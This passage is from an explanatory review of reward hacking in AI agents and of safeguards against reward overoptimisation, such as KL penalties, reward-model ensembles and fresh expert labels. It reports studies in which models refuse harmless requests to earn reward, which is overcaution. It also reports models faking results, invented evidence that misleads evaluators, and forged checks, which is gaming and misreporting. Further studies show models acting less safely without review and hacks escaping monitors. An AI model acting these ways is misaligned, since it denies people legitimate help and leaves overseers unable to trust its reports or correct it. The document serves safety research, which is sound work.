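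Even perfectly accurate reward scores would leave some risk, because the agent can learn the wrong reason for the reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes how agents in the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always on the right, learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Similarly, if every training machine kept its valuable files in a folder called `data`, an agent might learn to spare only that folder.

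### Refusing safe tasks

Over-refusal is the easiest of these failures to predict from the reward. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that answer questions about images and should refuse the risky ones. Their simplest reward looked mainly at whether the model refused:

| Request | Reward for refusing | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|
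| Risky | +3 | −3 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 |

Refusing an ambiguous request always earns a higher reward than answering it. Refusing can also earn more when the model can't tell whether a request is risky or harmless. If q is the probability that the request is risky, refusing earns 3q − 1.5(1 − q) on average, and answering earns the negative of that. Refusing is therefore better whenever q is above one third, even if the request is probably harmless.

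The researchers trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 649 questions. A much larger model judged whether each reply exploited the reward, for example with a needless refusal or a stock apology. It found such behaviour in 42.6% of the smallest model's replies, and in 48.1% when training and testing included ambiguous requests. The rate for the largest model was 18.3%, but the judge scored 54.9% of that model's replies lower than those it gave before reinforcement learning.

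A revised reward reduced exploitation in models of every size. It no longer favoured refusing ambiguous requests, and it gave credit for words shared with a reference answer. The exploitation rate fell from 42.6% to 25.5% for the smallest model and from 18.3% to 11.9% for the largest.

Yao and colleagues wrote these rewards by hand, so the percentages don't predict how often a score learned from experts would cause over-refusal. But human labels can contain the same bias, as they did for the OpenAI chatbot that refused every safe request.

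In a separate stress test, the reward gave 5 points for one exact apology and took away a point for most other replies, whatever the question. The judge found exploitation in 45.5% to about 68% of replies, depending on the training algorithm and model size. The researchers designed this reward to be exploited, so the test shows that models can learn to repeat a template but gives little evidence of how often they would do so under an ordinary reward.

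Models can act safely without refusing this often. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, placed 20 models at a decision point partway through a task and recorded their next action. When the task could be done safely, the most capable models rarely refused, and they acted unsafely in only 5% to 7% of cases. Open models with extra safety training refused more often than other open models. However, the study compared finished models, so it can't show which part of their training made the difference.

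Safety training can also reduce over-refusal, as MOSAIC did for Phi-4. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) found more mixed results after training six models to refuse harmful requests in plain text and checking whether they still used a search tool for harmless ones. Three models kept 95% to 99% of their harmless tool calls. Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped making them, and the sixth model produced repeated fragments of tool calls. The study trained each model only once, but its results suggest that a training recipe that leaves one model useful can make another nearly useless.

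### Care in words, not in actions

If a reward model gives too much weight to what an agent writes, the agent can learn to sound careful. Current models' actions already differ from their words. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matching versions of 384 harmful requests, both as ordinary chat and with tools available. They used fixed rules to spot forbidden tool calls, such as one that bypassed a required approval. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call in the matching run with tools.

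A judge that read only the chat replies would have missed these failures. But the versions with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording may explain part of the difference. Command R 7B had the lowest rate, but it wasn't especially careful. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

The contradiction can also occur within a single run. *Before Retrieval Begins* describes a model that declines a request in words after already making the tool call. The command-line equivalent would be an agent that deletes a folder and then explains why deleting it would be unwise.

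An agent can name a risk and then act unsafely anyway. Shang and colleagues found that models usually acted more safely when their reasoning identified the danger. But when a task could not be done safely, about half of Llama-3.1-8B's actions were unsafe even after it had stated the likely consequences. A reward model that gives points for mentioning risks would therefore reward many unsafe runs.

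### Inventing the evidence

An agent can go further and make up facts that justify its choice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by training one model to answer questions about long passages, using rewards learned from human judgements, and another to write programs. For each task, people judged answers to 250 questions from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer about a passage and ten for each program.

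After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' work, although its correctness barely improved. Wrong work had become more convincing:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

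The question-answering model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its invented evidence was more persuasive and included statistics that one evaluator cited as the reason for agreeing. The programs became harder to read and better at passing the few tests that evaluators wrote themselves. Faulty programs from the trained model could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while those from the earlier model typically failed the first one. This happened even when the trained model passed far fewer of the dataset's own tests (26.8%, compared with 58.3%).

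The evaluators spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs, so a lack of effort doesn't explain their mistakes. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards were the cause. The models were small by today's standards, and the judges were students and freelancers, but a security expert with five minutes per pair would face a similar problem. For example, a cleanup script can work on the three files the expert tries but destroy something else on a full server.

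Agents with access to a command line have since produced false evidence. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models long tasks with opportunities to cheat. In one, an agent had to train a model, evaluate it and report the results. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script and noticed that it never opened the trained model. It then submitted an empty model file alongside plausible, invented results. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

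Skipping required steps or forging their results was the most common kind of exploit, at 31% of the total. The share of runs with any exploit ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but relied less on reinforcement learning, had exploits in 0.6% of runs. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference.

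All 13 models cheated more on harder tasks, with Claude Opus 4.5's rate rising from zero to 1.2%. Newer models have replaced most of those tested, but the pattern suggests that an agent that makes every backup check on a small server might skip some on a large one.

Automatic checks of the evidence can fail if they are superficial. Yao and colleagues added a bonus for naming objects in the image and a penalty for words that matched neither the image's list of objects nor the reference answer. A model earned half the full bonus by naming a quarter of the listed objects, whether or not it used them correctly. Exploitation rose by 2 to 3 percentage points at all four model sizes. With 320 test questions, each increase could be due to chance, though this is less likely because all four models changed in the same direction.

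For chart questions, the researchers instead used an AI judge that looked at the image, and exploitation fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the difference to the judge's reliability, but they tried the two checks on different tasks, so other explanations are possible.

### Harm outside the judge's view

When the agent in the disk-space example uses temporary storage, it exploits a gap in what the score covers. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) studied such gaps with AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid-based puzzles from 2017. In the puzzles about flawed rewards, the agent receives an observed reward, while a hidden reward measures what the designers want.

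In Absent Supervisor, the agent can take a shortcut across a square where it loses points only if a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward penalises the violation either way. In Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrows on the track. It can earn more by stepping back and forth over one arrow than by wandering around without finishing a lap.

The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. Before training, the models did badly on both scores, with no comparable gap between the two scores.

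| Puzzle and model | Observed reward after training | Hidden reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | About 25 | About 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | About 40 | About 25 |
| Boat Race, 7B and 14B | About 22 | Near 0 |

The two smaller models also ended with a hidden reward near zero in Absent Supervisor. The larger models' hidden reward rose in this puzzle, though it stayed about 15 points below the observed one, so Çağatan and Zhao's conclusion that training fails to improve hidden safety is too strong for them here. Boat Race fits the conclusion better, since completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 45. Prompts that encouraged exploration and finer feedback on individual steps did not remove the gap between observed and hidden reward in Absent Supervisor.

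Smaller models found another way to avoid a penalty in a puzzle called Island Navigation, where the two rewards are the same. The agent loses a point for every step, and falling into the water ends the run. The models learned to head straight for the water, because drowning quickly lost them fewer points than wandering around. An agent that loses points for every risky-looking command might similarly learn to abandon long jobs early.

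The instructions in these experiments didn't explain the goal or any safety rule, which makes the tasks harder than most real ones. Telling a larger, untrained model to complete laps raised its hidden reward in Boat Race from −9 to 22. The rewards were also programmed, not learned from people. The study is therefore better evidence of how agents exploit a gap in a reward than of how often experts' comparisons would leave such a gap.

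An agent can also get a good hidden score by accident. In a test of whether agents let themselves be switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored about as high as possible because it mistook the switch for an object to collect. Security experts comparing only its actions might have rewarded the same misunderstanding.

Reward models can miss important information even when their labels are correct. Tien and colleagues tried a version of the feeding task in which the reward model's input left out the food. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way, and succeeded in only 4.0% of runs. When the input included the food, it succeeded in 97.3%. A robot trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% even though its own observations left out the food. A safety reward model would have the same problem if the experts knew which servers had backups but the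 trajectories didn't include that information.

Some agents also become less careful when nobody can intervene. Shang and colleagues rewrote scenarios so that nobody could review an action before it took effect, and 45 of 86 responses that had been safe became unsafe, according to AI judges. In one scenario, models that had held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company sent it once the user had approved the transfer in advance and become unavailable. The prior approval makes this a harder case than lack of supervision alone. Still, an agent trained where someone always answers its questions might learn to ask without learning what to do when nobody replies.

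### Whether reward hacking spreads

An agent that learns to fake backup checks might also become less honest in other work. Thaman cites several studies in which training on one kind of misbehaviour led to other kinds. In one, Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat at coding tasks also, in some tests, faked agreement with its developers' aims and attempted something like sabotage.

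Khursheed, Morris and Roger found much less spread in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026). They first gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b character training, which teaches a model to follow written principles. These included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then trained this version and the original model in coding environments that rewarded cheating. They measured the effect with programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating.

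The original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these tasks, and the character-trained models learned to cheat too. Both kinds of model became slightly more likely to take harmful actions in a separate test of agents, but extreme misbehaviour stayed near zero. Some of the effect of character training survived, as the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original on text-based tasks unlike the coding environments.

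This result is reassuring about one 20-billion-parameter model, but it doesn't overturn the earlier findings because the models and training methods differ. It also suggests that teaching an agent good principles first won't stop it from learning to exploit a faulty safety score.

In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers to these requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. Character-trained models took 120 steps to reach about the same rate. Of their harmful answers, 92% included reasoning that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One character-trained model called a makeshift knife "just a small weapon". An agent trained to check before deleting might similarly learn to reason that reading the folder's name counts as a check.

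A monitor can at least check for such reasoning. But after the training that rewarded cheating at coding, monitoring models caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's on one of the two sets of coding tasks. The researchers had not trained the models to evade monitors, and the character-trained models seem to have cheated on tasks where cheating was harder to spot. Training against a detector can make detection harder still by teaching a model to hide the behaviour it targets.

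## Whether safeguards against overoptimisation work

Training amplifies a score's errors gradually, so developers have several chances to intervene. They can use a penalty to keep the trained agent close to the original, score each run with several reward models, or have experts repeatedly judge the agent's new behaviour and correct the score. Researchers have tested penalties and groups of reward models quite thoroughly on chatbots, but have published much less about repeated expert judgements.

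### The KL penalty

During training, the KL penalty reduces the average score by β times the KL divergence between the trained agent and the starting agent. The penalty contains no information about where the score is wrong, and it relies on the reward model being fairly accurate on the kinds of runs the starting agent already produces.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the success of a KL penalty depends on how quickly large errors in the reward model become rare. Errors have a light tail if the chance of an error above t points falls at least exponentially as t grows, as it does with a bell curve, and a heavy tail if it falls more slowly.

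The penalty works better when the error has light tails. Suppose true safety and the error are independent and normally distributed, each with variance 1. The best policy under the penalty then raises the score by 2/β, and half of that gain is in true safety. True safety therefore rises by 1 point at β = 1 and by 10 points at β = 0.1. Kwa and colleagues prove a more general result for light-tailed errors: if the true reward has no upper bound, weakening the penalty raises its average without limit.

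Suppose the score's errors have a heavy tail, so that the starting agent produces runs overrated by at least t points with probability 1/t³. Training then raises the share of these runs to 1/t without changing the agent's other behaviour. This adds about 1 point or more to the average score, whatever t is. The table shows the KL divergence for this change, and for the same change if the errors followed a bell curve. The last column uses a different measure, explained below.

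| Error, t | Share of runs after training | KL divergence, bell curve | KL divergence, heavy tail | Rényi divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 5.0 | 0.37 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 50 | 0.08 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 0.01 | 6.9 |

With a heavy tail, the same gain in score takes less KL divergence as the errors get larger. In the last row, 999 out of 1,000 runs are what the starting agent would have done, so the average true reward barely changes. If the share of overrated runs shrinks a little more slowly, as 1/t^0.8, the average score grows without limit while the KL divergence still falls towards zero. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". On a server, the result could be worse than no improvement, because the one overrated run in 1,000 might wipe a database.

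The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. At t = 1,000, the starting agent produces an overrated run only once in a billion attempts.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two chat reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores of 16,000 replies from a Llama chatbot roughly followed a bell curve. So did the smaller model's scores for random text, but the larger model's were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for text that the larger model overrated. A chatbot that used the best result in 1% of its replies would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points. This suggests the errors were light-tailed too, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible text.

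Nobody has shown the same for scores of agents' actions. The tail depends on both the reward model and the agent, and a chatbot's replies are short and fairly uniform. If a reward model scores each command and adds up the scores, an agent could repeat an overrated command hundreds of times, and the error would grow with the length of the run. To measure the tail, developers would need a safety score for command sequences and a very large sample of runs.

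Light tails aren't enough to prevent overoptimisation if the errors depend on how safe a run is. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, a score is exact for very safe and very unsafe runs but noisy for ordinary ones. The highest scores then come almost entirely from ordinary runs with lucky errors, so pushing the score higher eventually stops helping. The researchers say that the average true safety of these runs approaches the overall average, but it actually approaches one standard deviation above it. They suspect that such dependence explains why earlier experiments found overoptimisation even though reward models seem to have light tails.

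They also note that a cap on the score prevents unlimited proxy reward. But the agent that falsely writes "backup verified" gains only 1 point, and a cap would rarely be low enough to prevent this.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence. Both use the same probability ratios, but KL divergence takes their logarithms before averaging, which shrinks the largest ratios. The version of Rényi divergence in the table averages first, so the Rényi penalty rises down the table while the KL penalty falls. Zhang and colleagues tested the Rényi penalty on rewards that they had made heavy-tailed and on attacks that searched for text the proxy reward overrated. In both tests, the proxy reward tracked the true reward better than it did with a KL penalty.

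*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests a method that steers training towards policies where small changes to the model's weights make little difference to the objective. Reward models tended to be more accurate for these policies. The method beat a KL penalty in several experiments with language models, including one where the model could exploit the AI judge grading its mathematics.

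### Several reward models

A developer can also fit several reward models and distrust a high score unless they agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious ways to combine the scores in such a group, called an ensemble. One uses the lowest score. The other is

average score − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement. Here are invented scores from five models, with λ = 0.5:

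| Command sequence | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes only expired logs | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Deletes logs with an unfamiliar tool | 0.0, 0.5, 1.0, 2.5, 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.65 |
| Writes "backup verified" without checking, deletes all logs | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The average ranks the unfamiliar tool above the careful deletion, and both cautious rules reverse that order. But all three rules rank the false report first, because every model scores it too highly.

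Coste and colleagues tested these rules with the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues, but in some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five small reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds.

With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 replies, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. Compared with single models, ensembles raised the final true reward by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced performance a lot. Combining a cautious rule with a small penalty therefore seems to work better than using a strong penalty alone.

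Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic, partly because they used human preference data for two of their three tasks. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data, but when two built on different language models each chose from the same 16 replies, their choices differed more than half the time.

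This diversity helped. When the largest reward models each picked the best of 64 summaries on their own, another reward model scored the pick higher than an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble built on one language model and 90% for one built on all five. Using the lowest score generally worked less well than the other ways of combining scores, although it had worked well for Coste and colleagues.

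Even the diverse ensembles shared some errors. About 8% of the replies in the helpfulness data contained lists, and people preferred these replies no more often than others, but after training about half of the chatbot's replies contained them. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was based on people's preferences. When the reward was for factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers.

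Eisenstein and colleagues point out that an ensemble can estimate uncertainty well near its training data but poorly far from it, because all its members may extrapolate in the same way. This is likely with security experts' labels. All five models could learn to score an action as safer when the words "backup verified" appear, or to rate `find` as harmless if the experts were instructed to. Models trained on different experts' answers would differ more, but they would all still lack data on anything missing from the runs those experts saw.

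Using the lowest score can also fail because comparisons don't fix a zero point. One model's scores may all be 10 points below another's, and the lowest score would then always come from that model. Eisenstein and colleagues avoided this by pushing the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. Labelling actions as safe or unsafe would also provide a common zero.

Recent work has made the limits of ensembles clearer. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for how many independent judges J correlated judges are worth:

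J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In one of their tests, four judges were worth only about 1.5. That implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which even a thousand judges would be worth less than two.

They also prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates a run by 2 points, the scores are the same as if the run were 2 points better, so low disagreement among the judges is weak evidence of safety.

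In their experiment with school mathematics problems, five judges scored 32 answers to each question. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of questions. Using the judges' lowest score instead, or penalising disagreement between them, raised this to 10.8%, a difference of one question out of 120. Ensembles outperformed single judges by 2.8 percentage points. The small model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the experiment is weak evidence about strong agents.

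In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion from theory. If the reward models' errors are unbiased, adding more models brings the trained policy close to one trained on the true reward, but errors the models share remain. Researchers still build on the cautious approach. For example, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to a method with no separate reward model.

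### Fresh labels

Experts can correct an error that all the reward models share if they see the behaviour that the error encourages. Partway through training, the developer samples runs from the updated agent, has experts judge them, refits the reward model and resumes training. In the earlier example, the starting agent falsely reported a backup check in one run out of 1,000, so an expert who judged 500 pairs of its runs would see about one false report. After training, 96% of runs contained one, so ten runs would be enough to expose the problem.

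However, if the developer pairs two runs from the new agent at random, both contain a false report about 92% of the time, and comparing them can't train the reward model to penalise false reports. The developer can avoid this by pairing each new run with one from the starting agent, or by asking the experts whether each run is safe. If the experts read only the agent's summary and not the command output, they may believe the false report, and their new labels would then reinforce the error.

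At five minutes per pair, a round of 200 pairs takes about 17 hours of expert time. The developer must also pay for retraining and testing each round. Choosing the pairs on which an ensemble disagrees might save effort, but the evidence is mixed. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which this did no better than random choice for language reward models, whereas ReQueST successfully used disagreement to search for unsafe behaviour.

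No published study appears to have measured how often security experts would need to relabel an agent's runs. The best reason to expect relabelling to help is still the failure in Pong described earlier, when nobody updated the labels. Coste and colleagues collected all their labels before training and left open whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep updating the reward model.

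### Deciding when to stop

The score being optimised can't show when to stop training, and a score from another model fitted to the same labels is only slightly better. Eisenstein and colleagues detected less reward hacking when they judged their trained models with a larger reward model fitted to the same preference data than when they used PaLM 2, a language model not fitted to that data.

A developer should therefore keep some experts out of the labelling and have them judge runs from each stage of training. These experts may share the other experts' blind spots, so the developer should also check outcomes, such as whether files survived and whether a restored backup works. Two kinds of evidence are useful because, as Afrin and Shihab show, a developer with only one outside measure cannot distinguish its noise from an error that all the judges share. Adding a second measure with independent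 errors makes this possible. Afrin and Shihab recommend measures that work differently, such as an exact check and a separate judge.

Afrin and Shihab tried to use their measurements to guarantee a limit on the damage from choosing among many answers. With 80 pairs, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. Direct testing needs less data to answer a simple question about accidents. If 3,000 independent runs cause no serious accident, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000 for tasks like those tested.

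Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer a way to estimate the effect of a KL penalty before training. The developer samples runs from the starting agent, obtains both the learned score and a trusted judgement of each, and calculates

predicted true safety = Σ (true safety × e^(score/β)) / Σ e^(score/β)

The ten command sequences used earlier to illustrate selection have an average true safety of 0 before training. The formula predicts that training raises this average to 0.50 at β = 1, 0.64 at β = 0.5 and 0.60 at β = 0.1, so the weakest penalty is slightly too weak. Held-out experts could supply the trusted judgements, and labels of "safe" or "unsafe" would also work.

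This warning takes little work to produce, but it can miss rare behaviour. If the starting agent makes a false report in one of every 1,000 runs, a sample of 200 runs has an 82% chance of containing none. The formula also assumes ideal training. In tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-n selection came close to the theoretical optimum, while the usual training methods fell well short of it.

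If the developer uses the held-out experts' judgements to choose among many versions of the agent, those experts' errors also influence the choice. The chosen version then needs a final test on new tasks, ideally with different experts.

### The catastrophe theorem

The theorem by Marklund and colleagues, mentioned earlier, assumes that the reward depends only on outcomes and that people fix it before the agent learns about its environment. To avoid catastrophe, they must supply at least this much information about what they want:

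bits ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over the environments the agent might face, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. D measures the gap between the lowest acceptable result and the result of maximising a reward unrelated to people's wishes. If those two results are 0.5 and 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is also one in a million, people must supply 2.3 million bits. At one bit and five minutes per comparison, supplying them would take more than 190,000 hours.

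The division by p is there because a safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it. The objective has to identify enough safe outcomes that the agent can reach at least one, whatever the environment.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. The agent is rewarded when outages are few and the software passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and changes the simulator so that the software still passes. A developer could forbid these changes, but couldn't list in advance every other way to game the reward.

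The theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good provides no information about any other. A useful safety score has to generalise, so the researchers also consider groups of outcomes with the same value. They argue that this helps little, because a group may be no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. That seems too pessimistic for some groups. An agent can nearly always reach the group "no required log is missing" by leaving the logs alone, so p is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. But the outcomes in that group are not equally safe, since the logs could be intact on a server that the agent has opened to attackers. The bound is small only if the score has learned broad groups in which every outcome is safe.

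The theorem also does not cover a score that experts keep correcting. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could do better if people gave feedback on its behaviour and it asked about outcomes it was unsure of, but they prove nothing about how much this would help. The score is still fixed between updates, and correcting it after an agent wipes a database does not undo the loss. Retraining is therefore a much better safeguard when experts find the error in a sandbox. If the developer stops updating the score after release, nobody corrects the errors that appear later.

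The theorem doesn't cover a score that judges the commands themselves either. An expert can object to loosening a safety threshold without predicting the blackout, and the agent can always choose a different command. These are advantages of judging actions, but they don't show that the agent is safe. Experts still have to recognise the danger. The agent's task reward also still depends on outcomes, so training would favour any harmful plan whose individual commands the reward model scores as acceptable.

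Marklund and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's capability when its objective is fixed. A developer could do this by stopping training early or penalising distance from a safe starting policy. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information about people's wishes can allow some improvement if the limit is tight enough. The proof shows that a suitable objective and limit exist but doesn't identify them, and an objective fitted to experts' comparisons may not be suitable. A developer would still have to find the limit by testing.

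For such tests, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, propose comparing the agent's results with the value of having no agent and the value of a world whose state has nothing to do with what people want. Suppose a working server is worth 100 if nobody runs the agent, and 0 if its disk holds random data. An agent that loses a cache might reduce the server's value to 98, a loss of 2%, while one that wipes the main database might reduce it to 20, a loss of 80%.
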